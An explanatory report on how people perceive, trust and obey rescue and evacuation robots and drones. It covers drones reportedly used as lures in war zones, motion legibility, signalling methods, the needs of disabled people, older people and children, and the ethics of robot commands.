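A silent child in a cupboard and an empty room can sound the same through a robot's microphone, so operators shouldn't mark a room as clear just because nobody answered. Operators also can't use a robot to calm a child by taking off a mask to show the person underneath, which is one of the fire service's best tools. *Learn Not to Burn* (2014), a preschool lesson from the US National Fire Protection Association, has the teacher put on a mask and then take it off to reveal a friendly helper. The closest equivalent for a robot is a rescuer's face on a screen or a rescuer's voice.

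### The same drone can bring tea or a grenade

A person who hides from a helpful robot in a war zone may be acting sensibly. Kyiv Post describes a wounded Ukrainian border guard named Kupin, who was lying about a hundred metres from Russian positions when a drone came down, watched him and left. It returned carrying something. "I thought it was my end," he said. The drone dropped hot tea and a note, and its operators then suggested that he crawl after it to a place where infantry could meet him.

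Kupin had little information to judge by because small drones rarely have visible signs of which side operates them. The Droning Company, a trade blog, notes that crewed military vehicles usually carry identifying marks, but people on the ground can hardly ever tell a friendly drone from an enemy one. It quotes another wounded soldier, Serhiy, who called his encounter "a lottery".

Someone who recognises a robot's model may still not know what it is there to do. *Lethal Precision Without Accountability* (Syed, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) cites a retired US officer who saw Israeli forces in Gaza fit the same small drones with rifles, racks of bomblets, loudspeakers or pepper spray, depending on the mission. Other forces attach grenades to consumer drones. Ground robots also serve different purposes. The Euromaidan Press article about Antonina Horuzha's rescue also mentions a Ukrainian ground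 robot that held a position for a month and a half with a heavy machine gun.

The formula for deciding whether to follow a robot through smoke applies here too. Suppose a wounded soldier has a 60 per cent chance of surviving if he stays hidden, 90 per cent if he shows himself to a friendly drone and 10 per cent if he shows himself to a hostile one. He should come out only if he is more than 62.5 per cent sure that the drone is friendly. Frontliner's *A drone overhead*, a guide for Ukrainian civilians, treats any drone overhead as a threat. That is good advice near the front, though people who follow it will sometimes hide from a drone that could have helped them.

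Some people approach the robot anyway. UNITED24 Media's *AFU Drone Guides Ukrainian Woman to Safety Across Destroyed Bridge* describes a woman leaving Russian-occupied Oleshky who waved her Ukrainian passport at a drone. Its operator guided her across the damaged Antonivskyi Bridge to Ukrainian soldiers. The passport helped the operator identify her, but she couldn't learn from it who was flying the drone, and waving it could have put her in danger if the drone had been Russian.

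### Reports of drones used as lures

Middle East Eye's *War on Gaza* reported in April 2024 that Israeli quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) had played recordings of crying babies and women in Gaza's Nuseirat refugee camp, then fired at people who came out to help. Al Majalla's *Sounds of screams and barks* includes similar testimony from residents.

The fact-checking site Snopes (2024) could neither confirm nor rule out the Nuseirat reports. The journalist behind them said she had interviewed at least five witnesses and spoken to many others who feared being recorded, and Snopes rejected the argument that Israel lacked the technology. But Snopes found only one video, and noted that stories about enemies using a crying baby as bait are an old form of war propaganda. Israel's army had made a similar, unverified accusation against Hamas a few months earlier.

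Accounts from Lebanon have since added to the evidence. Chamseddine's *In South Lebanon, Israeli Drones Use the Sound of Crying Children* quotes Hashem, a paramedic who heard a drone play children's screams one night and the sound of an ambulance another time. Hashem thought the aim was partly to frighten people into leaving and partly to draw someone out and identify them. It is well established that drones can carry loudspeakers. The evidence that operators use them to lure people is weaker because it rests mostly on residents' testimony, but the accounts from the two places are similar.

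These reports can change behaviour whether or not they are accurate. One 19-year-old in Nuseirat said he heard babies crying but stayed inside because he had seen warnings on social media. People who have seen those warnings may also stay inside when a neighbour's child is really crying. A paramedic who has heard a drone imitate an ambulance has reason to worry that patients will no longer come out for a real one.

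Israeli soldiers in Gaza killed three Israeli hostages in December 2023 after troops had taken their pleas for help as lures. The army's inquiry, *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023), found that soldiers heard cries of "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew from a building and thought they were a trick. Troops had found a note reading "Help", which they thought was bait. On 14 December drone footage showed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages", but the army suspected a trap because there were barrels nearby. The next day soldiers shot all three men, one of whom was waving a white flag. A commander had called to the last survivor in Hebrew to come out, but two soldiers didn't hear the order to hold fire because of the noise of a tank.

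The hostages had used speech, writing and a flag, but soldiers who had encountered real traps misread all three. The Ukrainian drone operator who spotted a couple's SOS sign took it seriously, and the couple survived. The soldiers and the operator probably reacted differently because their armies had learned to expect different things.

None of these accounts describes a hostile machine posing as a rescue robot. But an enemy could easily copy the message painted for Horuzha, and one convincing fake might make people refuse the next real robot.

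A hostile machine can also give an instruction worth obeying. L'Orient Today's *Israeli strike kills 3 including child in southern Lebanon* (2026) reports that an Israeli drone ordered farmers in the Marjayoun district to leave their land. A farmer who believed a strike might follow had good reason to go, even knowing the drone was hostile.

### Telling where a robot is going

A robot's movement is legible if an observer who doesn't know the robot's goal can work it out quickly and correctly. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished this from predictability, which is how well a movement matches what people expect when they already know the goal. An injured stranger usually doesn't know the goal, so legibility matters more to them.

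Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for this. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. In their model, the probability that an observer assigns to a goal, after seeing part of the path, is proportional to:

P(goal) × exp(D − c − r)

- P(goal) is how likely the observer thought that goal was before the robot moved.
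- D is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the start.
- c is the cost of the path so far.
- r is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from where the robot is now.

Cost can simply mean distance in metres. Suppose a robot enters a room and heads for a doorway 4 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right, while an injured woman lies 4 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left. If the robot drives straight to the doorway, then halfway across the room it is 2.06 metres from the doorway and 2.50 metres from her. If it first swings out to the right, it can be 2.06 metres from the doorway and 3.20 metres from her at that point. The detour adds about 44 centimetres to the trip.

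| Path, seen halfway across | Her belief in the doorway if she began undecided | Her belief if she began 90% sure it was coming for her |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the doorway | 61% | 15% |
| Swinging right first | 76% | 26% |

The curved path is more legible than the straight one, but less predictable. If the woman expects the robot to come for her, though, she will still think it probably will, even when it takes the curved path. A frightened person may therefore need to hear or read where the robot is going.

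Dragan and Srinivasa showed 432 people online videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot and a human arm. They compared direct movements with legible ones, which are designed to make the target clear. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. They tended to identify it correctly sooner when the movement was legible, though the effect was small (η² = 0.02, or about 2 per cent of the variation in scores). The other participants rated how well each movement matched what they had expected, and they rated the robot's direct path no higher than its legible one. The researchers then asked five more people how the robot would reach for an object and got five different answers. The public may therefore not share a clear expectation of how a robot moves, which would make predictable movement hard to design.

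In a second experiment with 297 people, exaggerating the path more helped only up to a point. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most extreme path were less confident about the robot's target than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think it was heading somewhere else entirely. A rescue robot that exaggerates its path too much might look broken.

Later studies, summarised in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), found that legible movement can also improve perceived safety, comfort and trust.

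### Comparing body language, lights, speech and text

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for a robot to signal its next move. The researchers made 78 clips, each about ten seconds long, of the four-legged robot Spot starting to move, turning, passing a pedestrian or meeting one at a crossing. Spot gave no signal, one signal, two that matched or two that conflicted. Each of 210 people online watched ten clips. After each clip, they predicted the robot's next action from six options and rated how confident they were and how much they trusted the robot to move safely around people.

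| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 14% | about 4.7 |
| Body language, such as leaning or crouching | about 44% | about 4.2 |
| Lights | about 58% | No significant difference from no signal |
| Speech | about 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text | about 88% | above 5.5 |

Without a signal, people did no better than random guessing among six options, which would be right about 17 per cent of the time, yet they were moderately confident. With body language, they were right three times as often but slightly less confident. A person near a rescue robot may therefore step confidently into its path, and the operator can infer little from that confidence about whether the person has understood.

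Average trust ranged from about 4.5 with no signal to just over 5 with speech or text, but the differences weren't statistically significant. A robot can be much easier to understand without people trusting it much more.

Two matching signals didn't improve accuracy over speech or text alone, although matching pairs drawn from lights, speech and text gave the highest confidence (about 6.1). Conflicting signals made people less confident than matching ones did, but no less confident than they were with no signal. That is worrying, because a robot that leans left while its display reads "TURNING RIGHT" is giving at least one false signal, which should make people much less sure.

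The experiment probably overstates how well text and speech work. The words nearly repeated the correct answer on the questionnaire, and the researchers enlarged the display in every clip. In the earlier test of evacuation robots, distant viewers could hardly use a small tablet. Participants also saw a diagram explaining the signals beforehand, which people trapped under rubble won't have. Body language is still worth having as a backup because it needs no shared language or extra hardware.

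People can't tell from "TURNING LEFT" why a robot is there. Someone lying on the floor would find "Going past you to the door" more useful because it gives both the movement and the purpose.

### A robot that confronts an attacker

Some emergency robots might need to seem threatening to one person and safe to everyone else. McClurg and Alan Wagner had 150 men play a school attacker in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, where two students carried out a massacre in 1999. In most versions, a robot tried to distract the attacker. There were on average 35.2 simulated victims in five minutes with no robot, and 18.8 (46.6 per cent fewer) with a robot that raced into the attacker's path using a siren, flashing lights and smoke.

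The aggressive approach doesn't account for all of that. When a robot with the same siren, lights and smoke only followed five metres behind the attacker, there were an average of 24.8 victims, compared with 18.8 for the aggressive robot, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.094). Adding smoke to the aggressive robot's lights and siren had a clearer effect, cutting the average from 29.2 to 18.8.

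The simulated students couldn't misread the robot, because the software had them hide or flee according to fixed probabilities. Real students might run from it into danger, or follow it. McClurg and Wagner gave the robot waving, lit arms based on an earlier evacuation robot, so a student who had seen such a guide in a drill could follow this one to the gunman. They also suggest using robots that already clean the school, which would mean a familiar machine suddenly behaving like a weapon. They acknowledge that smoke might slow people's escape and that an aggressive approach could endanger bystanders. An experiment with people playing the students is needed to test how frightened students would interpret the robot.

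### How people could identify a rescue robot

Markings are the cheapest form of identification, and in an ordinary fire they are probably enough, since few people have a reason to build a fake rescue robot. They work less well in war because an enemy can copy them. The laws of war restrict the use of the red cross emblem and forbid armies from faking protected status in order to kill, which may deter some forces. But if an army uses the same robot sometimes to carry ammunition and sometimes to carry civilians, its enemy will learn to fire at the robot regardless of its markings.

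A robot could play a message in a voice the trapped child knows, such as the mother's, or, better, connect them by phone. The reports of recorded cries show why sound alone is weak proof, and software can now imitate a particular person's voice. A live conversation is harder to fake, especially if the listener asks something only the real person would know. The child may be too frightened to think of a question, so the mother should mention a pet's name or a family joke without being asked.

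Public education about robots could follow the example of firefighters, who show children each piece of equipment and let them hear the sound of the mask. Saunders, in *Overcoming Children's Fear of Firefighter Gear*, recommends returning to the classroom if a child is still scared. One visit may not be enough, since some children shrank from the crawling firefighter. People should likewise see a robot switched off first, and later with its lights, motors and voice on.

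Indiana University tells children never to hide or run away from firefighters. This is sound advice because a person in firefighting gear inside a burning house is almost certainly a firefighter. But it would be dangerous to apply the rule to robots everywhere, because teaching Ukrainian or Lebanese children never to hide from a drone could get them killed. Near a front line, people need to be taught about a particular robot that will come at a particular time.

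Authentication means checking that a machine or person is genuine by using something an impostor wouldn't have. Arrangements made in advance can do this without special technology. Ukrainska Pravda's *Six civilians evacuated from Kupiansk with help of drone* (2026) describes six people who walked more than 20 kilometres through dangerous territory. Ukrainian forces and police had planned the route beforehand, and drone operators watched over it using lights. An enemy could copy a light, but would also have to know where and when to show it.

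Rescue services could do something similar by texting residents a short code that the robot then displays. The code should change often, since anyone who sees it can copy it. People without a working phone wouldn't receive it. The code also shows only that the robot is genuine, so operators would still have to stop an enemy from taking over its controls.

For someone with no phone and no warning, the robot's behaviour may be the best evidence of its purpose. Kupin's drone had already found him, so an attacker who only wanted to kill him had no reason to bring him tea. The tea wasn't proof, because an enemy hoping to capture him might also have brought it. Still, if there is time, a rescue robot could stop well short of a frightened person, put down water and a note, and back away before asking them to come closer.

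## How do age, disability and illness change what works?

A robot that has to help whoever it finds should give the same short message in several forms, because it usually can't tell in time what a person can perceive. A deaf person won't hear it explain itself, and putting down a bottle of water and a note does little to reassure someone who can't see them. Blind people also need to hear about hazards and exits, and people with dementia need instructions one step at a time. Young children may copy a robot's mistakes. Injured people seem to accept a robot readily when they can see a clinician on its screen.

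The evidence on age, disability and illness comes almost entirely from calm places such as hospitals, schools and care homes. Most emergency experiments used healthy students or other young adults, and the smoke-alarm experiment by Nayyar and colleagues admitted only people who could climb stairs. The combined effect of fear and impairment is largely untested, so a design that works for a blind person in calm conditions may fail them in a fire.

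### Blind and low-vision people

Someone who can't see a robot can still hear it and feel its movement through a handle. Many blind people are also well practised at moving without sight. Sighted people in thick smoke need the same kind of help but lack that practice, so research on guide robots is useful for evacuation in general.

In *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (Kim, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 18 blind or low-vision people aged 34 to 77 walked with a Labrador-sized four-legged robot. Fifteen normally used a cane and three a guide dog. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, the robot led each person to a restroom and back, explaining things aloud in one direction and staying silent in the other. Fourteen participants compared it with their usual cane or dog on a scale from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). The robot averaged +0.67 when silent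 and +1.48 when it spoke.

Participants also rated how useful each kind of remark was.

| What the robot said | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| It was avoiding an obstacle | 5.0 |
| The floor was wet | 5.0 |
| They were passing an exit | 5.0 |
| They were leaving a room and entering a hallway | 4.9 |
| "Going forward" and other directions | 4.6 |
| There was a vending machine on the left | 4.5 |
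| The weather looked good | 4.3 |

Every participant gave the highest possible rating to the remarks about obstacles, wet floors and exits. Cane users said they often notice a wet floor too late, and a guide dog will steer around one without its owner learning why. Most people liked hearing directions because they could prepare for a turn, but two gave the directions the lowest possible rating. One could already feel the direction through the handle, and the other thought constant updates would become tiring. One participant wanted descriptions of the surroundings only in unfamiliar places.

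Almost all of these ratings are close to the maximum, so they are little help in deciding what to leave out when time is short. In a fire, a robot can leave out the weather and the vending machine. A guide robot should probably mention hazards and turns just before the person reaches them, and exits as it passes them.

The type of handle matters as much as what the robot says. Sixteen of the 18 participants preferred a rigid handle to a flexible leash. When the leash was slack, they noticed the robot's movements late, and some mistook a sidestep for a turn. They also preferred gradual turns to turns on the spot. The robot walked on their left, and one woman said that when it made a fast left turn on the spot, she "felt it was going to run me over". A sidestep towards the person was the least clear movement, so a robot should speak before making one.

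People differ in how much they want a robot to say. *From Woofs to Words* (2026) compared three amounts of robot speech with seven legally blind people. According to Binghamton University, they preferred a robot that explained the route beforehand and described the surroundings on the way. In *WanderGuide* (2025), however, people who mainly wanted to reach their destination preferred concise information. Most people in an emergency presumably have the same priority, so a robot should say little by default and let the person ask for more.

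Blind people don't hand over control completely. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots*, describes museum visitors who kept choosing when to follow a robot and when to act on their own. A researcher quoted by UMass Amherst says guide-dog handlers feel unsafe with a robot that is either fully passive or fully autonomous. If an evacuation robot ignores a tug on its handle, the person holding it may let go.

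A robot that gets stuck is a more serious problem for a blind person than for a sighted one, and in an evacuation there may be nobody left to help. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a guide robot repeatedly had trouble getting past a slanted wall. Participants had to call for help and explain the situation before actors moved the robot. Several said they would feel uncomfortable asking strangers to do this, especially because the robot was heavy.

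Before a faulty robot shuts down, it should tell a blind person where the nearest wall or handrail is and which way leads out, if it still has that information. Telling people to use the exit signs and then going silent is sensible with sighted people, but a blind person can't use the signs and would be left without a guide in an unfamiliar corridor. The robot should also call a human operator, who can keep talking to the person after the robot has stopped moving.

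### Deaf people and wheelchair users

The experiments on evacuation robots provide almost no evidence about deaf people or wheelchair users. The nearest evidence on hearing comes from four of Kim and colleagues' participants, who had hearing loss as well as poor sight. All four wanted the robot to walk as quietly as possible so that they could concentrate on their surroundings. Some of the other participants wanted to hear its footsteps so that they knew where it was, so no single volume would have suited everybody.

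Pointing arms and a written display should work about as well for a deaf person with good sight as for anyone else, provided the person is looking. A deaf person who is asleep or facing away won't notice a siren, so the robot has to get their attention with a flashing light or by moving into view. It may have to touch a sleeping person or shake the bed.

A wheelchair user may understand and trust a robot but still be unable to follow it to the closest exit if the route includes stairs. The robot's map should include step-free routes and protected places to wait, and the robot should tell rescuers who is waiting there. It can keep the person company, but it can't replace a crew with an evacuation chair. A paraplegic man who twice escaped from the 69th floor of the World Trade Center needed helpers both times.

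### People with dementia or delirium

Delirium is less stable than dementia. *Effect of a communication robot in the prevention of postoperative delirium* (Imai, 2025) describes it as a disturbance of attention and awareness that develops rapidly and fluctuates through the day. Someone who followed an instruction an hour ago may not be able to follow it now, so a robot shouldn't rely on what worked earlier.

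Two reviews reach different conclusions about whether robots reduce agitation, although their estimates are nearly the same. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, combined four trials and found that agitation fell by 0.36 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.56). Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, also combined four trials, some of them with the same patients, and found a fall of 0.32, but their interval of −0.07 to 0.71 includes no effect, and they rated the evidence as very low certainty.

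Much of the disagreement is probably statistical. Kim and Jeon used a correction that usually widens the interval when there are few trials, which is safer with only four. The trials also mostly tested PARO, the robot seal, in repeated sessions over weeks, so even if PARO does calm people in a care home, that may not apply to a stranger's robot, which has to calm them in minutes.

The people a rescue robot meets are likely to be those whom PARO, a robotic seal, helps least. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from PARO, and the researchers recommended it only for people with low to moderate agitation. An alarm at night in a nursing home could make many residents more agitated than that.

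Hospital evidence is a little closer to an emergency. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO ROBOT INTERACTION DECREASES PAIN AND AGITATION SCORES IN HOSPITALIZED OLDER ADULTS*, gave 45 patients with dementia, delirium or both two one-hour sessions with PARO, while 42 others spent the time with a research assistant. Pain and agitation scores fell with PARO, but that alone doesn't show whether PARO works better than a person who sits down and talks, which is what a rescue service would need to know.

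Older patients often like robots when staff introduce them well. *A Robot-Mediated Activity Using the Nao Robot to Promote COVID-19 Precautionary Measures* reports that 98 per cent of patients in geriatric facilities enjoyed a session in which the small humanoid Nao taught them health precautions. Nobody left out of fear. But only 83 per cent of patients thought they had understood the activity, compared with 97 per cent of the people accompanying them. About one patient in six may therefore have enjoyed the session without understanding the instructions, so an evacuation robot should not treat enjoyment as a sign of understanding.

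*Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* reviews studies in which some participants called robotic pets "creepy", rejected them or tried to harm them. Others became distressed because they cared about the robot. One person worried about the welfare of a robotic cat that kept meowing, and some thought the cat was falling when it rolled over. People who react with this kind of concern might stop to help a rescue robot that wobbles or beeps.

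The cat's owners had mistaken it for a living animal, a common kind of error. A professional interviewed for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* had seen people with dementia mistake pet-shaped and baby-shaped robots for real beings. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* lists two further mistakes: believing that a robot's feelings are genuine, and not knowing that a person is guiding it. A plain machine on tracks won't be mistaken for a pet, but a confused person might think its voice belongs to someone hidden inside.

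Showing people a familiar face may work better than giving the robot a familiar shape. Care home staff interviewed for *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness* saw residents with dementia enjoy video calls with their families through a robot. One resident smiled and wasn't agitated afterwards. This supports connecting a frightened person to a relative by phone or video. But an older person quoted in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* rejected the idea of a robot imitating a relative's voice: "If it's the son, then it's the son, then I can react to that."

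The best evidence on giving instructions comes from handwashing. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) tested a computer that watched six people with moderate to severe dementia and prompted them through each step. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities* reports that in a six-person handwashing trial, apparently the same one, participants completed 11 per cent more steps alone and had 60 per cent fewer interactions with carers. The trial was small and handwashing is very different from using a stairwell, but the method suits dementia well because the person doesn't have to remember the next step. A robot could say "Stand up", wait until the person is standing, and only then say "Hold this rail".

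### Children

Young children may understand an instruction without being able to judge whether its source is reliable. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested how far a group of robots could sway people's judgement of something plainly visible. Each participant sat with three Nao robots and said which of three lines matched a fourth. The robots answered first, and on 12 of the 18 questions they all gave the same wrong answer.

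The 22 children aged seven to nine who sat with the robots made more mistakes on the 12 questions that the robots answered wrongly than 21 children who did the task alone. They did no worse on the other six questions, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. Of the children's wrong answers, 74 per cent matched the robots'. Each question had two wrong answers, so wrong guesses made carelessly would have matched about half the time. The robots had no detectable effect on 20 adults, although another 20 adults conformed to human actors who gave the same wrong answers.

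Vollmer and colleagues didn't test children with human actors, so a group of classmates might have swayed them even more than the robots did. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who introduced the robots. If so, children could still follow a mistaken robot in a fire, because a robot with a badge also has adult authority behind it.

Later experiments have had mixed results, and none of those described here is an exact replication. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), a robot defended a wrong answer to a geometry problem against 22 secondary school students. All of them had shown that they knew the relevant reasoning, yet 14 accepted the robot's answer, three immediately and 11 after a debate. No human argued the same case for comparison, and some students may have agreed just to end the conversation.

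In *Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025), 72 children aged 9 to 14 played an imitation game in groups of four. When the robot Nao mimed an action oddly, they tended to copy another child instead. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* tested 168 children aged four to seven in a word game with a human or robot partner. The older children trusted the partner less than younger children and adults did, and became still more sceptical after it made errors.

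The difference may lie in what the children could check. In the word game, the partner's mistakes became obvious, and in the imitation game, the children could copy another child. A child alone with a rescue robot has neither advantage and may not notice that the robot is heading the wrong way, so an operator should watch the whole route.

Other people's behaviour could also make someone more willing to cooperate with a robot that is right. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (2025), 58 children watched a robot share LEGO bricks with another child and 58 watched it keep them. When the children then played with the robot, the average cooperation rate was 81 per cent in the first group and 36 per cent in the second. Pusceddu and colleagues found that children imitated the Nao robot more when the child who usually moved first imitated it. If there are several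 children in a room, the robot could start with the boldest one. If a parent is there, they should take hold of the robot first, and the robot shouldn't try to lead the child away from the parent.

### Patients and injured people

Pain, blood loss and strong medication can make it hard to concentrate, and a person under an oxygen mask may be unable to talk. Hospital studies mostly leave such people out. In *Assessment of the Acceptability and Feasibility of Using Mobile Robotic Systems*, Chai, Dadabhoy and colleagues (2021) used a four-legged robot to interview 40 medically stable patients in a Boston emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic. A clinician drove the robot to each patient and asked questions over a video link.

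Thirty-seven patients (92.5 per cent) were satisfied with the robot, and 33 considered the interview as satisfactory as one in person. Thirty-five were satisfied with the sound, which is encouraging for a noisy department. The researchers had invited 51 patients, ten of whom didn't consent. Even if everyone who didn't take part would have disliked the robot, 73 per cent of those invited would still have been satisfied.

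The patients were also accepting a clinician on a screen, not just a robot, so the study can't show that they would have answered a machine that asked the questions itself. During a pandemic, they also had a good reason to prefer a visitor who couldn't infect them.

People are warier of robots that use needles. Chai and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 Americans without showing them a particular robot. About 76 per cent thought a robot would be useful for measuring vital signs without contact and 66 per cent for a remote interview, but only 42 per cent for drawing blood and 39 per cent for placing a drip. A robot should therefore start by observing an injured person and asking questions, and do nothing painful until a clinician has explained it.

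Staff beside the patient may see problems that the remote doctor doesn't. In *Telepresence Robots at the Urology and Emergency Department* (Laigaard, Fredskild and Fojecki, 2022), urologists at a Danish hospital saw patients through a robot. The urologists thought a physical examination was necessary in 13 per cent of encounters, but the caregivers at the bedside would have preferred the doctor to be there in 31 per cent. A patient trapped in rubble has no caregiver beside them, so the doctor should ask about things the camera can't show, such as numbness or cold. Yes-or-no questions are best, because a patient who can't speak can answer by tapping once or twice.

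### One message in several forms

A person who doesn't respond to a shouted instruction may be deaf, confused, frozen with fear or unable to speak English, and these can all look the same. This makes it hard for a robot to work out the cause and choose the best way to communicate with each person.

Guessing a person's impairment is risky, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a robot guesses correctly 80 per cent of the time and uses only the form of message that suits its guess. If that form reaches 90 per cent of people after a correct guess and 20 per cent after a wrong one, the robot reaches 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76 per cent of people. Now suppose the robot doesn't guess, but speaks, shows the same words and offers a handle, and each of these reaches only 60 per cent of people. If the failures are independent, all three fail 0.4³, or about 6 per cent, of the time, so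 the robot reaches about 94 per cent of people.

In practice, one problem can block several forms of a message at once. Smoke hides both a light and a written sign, and someone with severe dementia may not understand the message in any form. The forms should therefore depend on different senses, and a light and a screen shouldn't count as two if smoke can hide both. Adding a second signal to speech or text didn't make viewers of the Spot clips more accurate, but a second signal mainly helps people who miss the first.

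More signals can also confuse people. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* mentions that users with dementia had problems with the combination of spoken and visual cues from a robot called MARIO. A robot can reduce this risk by giving the same message in every signal and keeping a slow pace. It could say "Fire. Hold this handle," keep the same words on its screen, light up the handle and move it within reach. Then it should wait a few seconds for any response, such as a word, a nod or a hand on the handle, and continue in the form the person used.

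## May a robot command or deceive someone in order to save them?

A robot may order people out of a dangerous building when a firefighter in its place would be right to do so. It shouldn't threaten them, and it should leave decisions about withholding bad news to a human rescuer. Adults who understand the danger may still refuse to leave, and a robot shouldn't use force or lies to make them.

In experiments, many people obey a robot even when they would rather not. These results show how much influence a robot can have, but they can't settle these ethical questions.

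### Five principles for evacuation robots

In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner proposes five principles for designers, and says researchers should refine them if necessary:

1. Do no harm. The robot must not send people towards danger, block an exit or slow people down by drawing a crowd.
2. Communicate clearly with as diverse a population as possible, whatever their age, language or disability.
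3. Be authoritative. Flashing lights like those on police cars, forceful gestures and firm commands can help, while childish or overly commercial designs don't suit the job.
4. Attract attention, but keep interactions short.
5. When the situation demands it, evacuate as many people as possible as fast as possible. During a shooting, the robot should tell people to shelter where they are instead.

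Wagner rejects the argument that an untested robot is better than none, and wants developers to show that a robot will do no harm before anyone deploys it. No robot could meet that standard if it meant never choosing a wrong exit, but Wagner also calls it a "reasonable" guarantee. The standard matters more when a robot has authority, because its mistakes can hurt more people if more of them obey it.

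Wagner considers it acceptable for a robot to demand that people leave, since it is trying to save their lives. Threatening people who refuse is probably unethical, and so is the general use of lies or exaggeration to make them comply. Withholding information may be acceptable. First responders sometimes withhold news of a loved one's death if they think it would stop someone from leaving, and Wagner suggests that future robots might do the same.

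Threats and warnings can be hard to tell apart. "Smoke will reach this floor soon" is a warning if it is true. "I'm leaving in one minute to look for other people" is also a warning if the robot will leave, but if the robot is bluffing, it is both a threat and a lie. To tell the difference, a designer can ask whether the robot would still have reason to say the sentence if it were not trying to change the person's mind.

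### Why a robot might need to give orders

The best argument for letting a robot give orders is that delay can be fatal. Many people assume that an alarm is false and do nothing, and a polite question gives them one more thing to discuss. In NIST's World Trade Center simulations, such delays nearly tripled the time people needed to get clear of a fire. People who wait too long may find the stairs full of smoke and no longer be able to choose whether to leave. An order can end the discussion because it implies that someone has already judged the danger to be real. If the order was unnecessary, they have usually lost only a few minutes.

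This argument depends on the order being right. Many survivors from the south tower in 2001 had ignored the official announcement. Unnecessary orders can also make people less willing to comply later. Workers who had lost wages in earlier evacuations of the same towers became reluctant to leave.

A robot's authority is also easy to copy. If a beacon and a firm voice are enough to make people obey, a thief can buy both and use them to get people out of an office. Building managers can reduce this risk by telling staff what the real robot looks like and having it give orders only when the building's alarm is sounding.

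### How readily people obey

Experiments on overtrust suggest that people may obey a robot too readily. Obedience studies test this more directly by having a robot tell people to do something they don't want to do.

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) compared people's obedience to a small Nao robot and to a man in a lab coat when the task was renaming computer files. It concluded that a robot can pressure people into continuing very tedious work. Two of the researchers write in a World Economic Forum article that participants were told three times they could leave whenever they liked. If someone tried to stop, the robot or the man responded with up to four prods, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue." People who kept insisting could go.

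Participants argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some carried on but said afterwards that it might have been broken. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the paper's point that people may transfer the robot's authority to a human. Some participants may therefore have been obeying the university when they did what the robot said.

Geiskkovitch and colleagues, from the same laboratory, compared three kinds of machine in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*. Obedience seemed to depend more on how much authority people thought a robot had than on its body. SWPS University in Poland reports a 2025 version in which people renamed an average of 224 files for the humanoid robot Pepper and 355 for a human. An evacuee who obeyed a robot this reluctantly could still move too slowly to escape.

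*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) tested whether people would obey a robot that ordered them to hurt someone. It used a milder version of Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which a scientist told volunteers to give another person electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 of 20 people pressed all ten shock buttons when a robot gave the orders, and 18 of 20 did so when a professor gave them.

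| Task and robot | Obeyed the robot | Obeyed a person |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming files, Nao | 46% | 86% |
| Renaming files, disc-shaped robot | 38% | 86% |
| Renaming files, computer server | 50% | 86% |
| Renaming files, Pepper | 63% | 75% |
| Giving shocks, humanoid robot | 90% | 90% |

The figures for shocks were equal, but the groups were so small that there could still be a real difference of almost 20 percentage points. All of these robots also told people to continue what they were already doing, whereas an evacuation robot has to make people stop. That may be harder, although in a fire, following the robot's instruction is also good for them.

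Some of this obedience may come from a reluctance to be rude. Across versions of Milgram's experiment, an average of about 55 per cent of people continued to the highest shock when stopping meant confronting the experimenter, compared with about 11 per cent when it didn't. In *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you* (2021), James Young, one of the researchers behind the file experiments, warned that humanlike robots can be "dangerously persuasive".

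### Firm without being domineering

More authority doesn't always make a robot more persuasive. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, had a robot try to change people's answers in difficult tests of attention and memory. It persuaded them more as a peer than as an authority figure that controlled rewards and penalties, and more when it offered rewards than when it imposed penalties. The researchers suggest that people may have doubted the robot's right to be in charge, found it domineering or felt it threatened their freedom. In University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, Saunderson advises designers to make robots collaborative.

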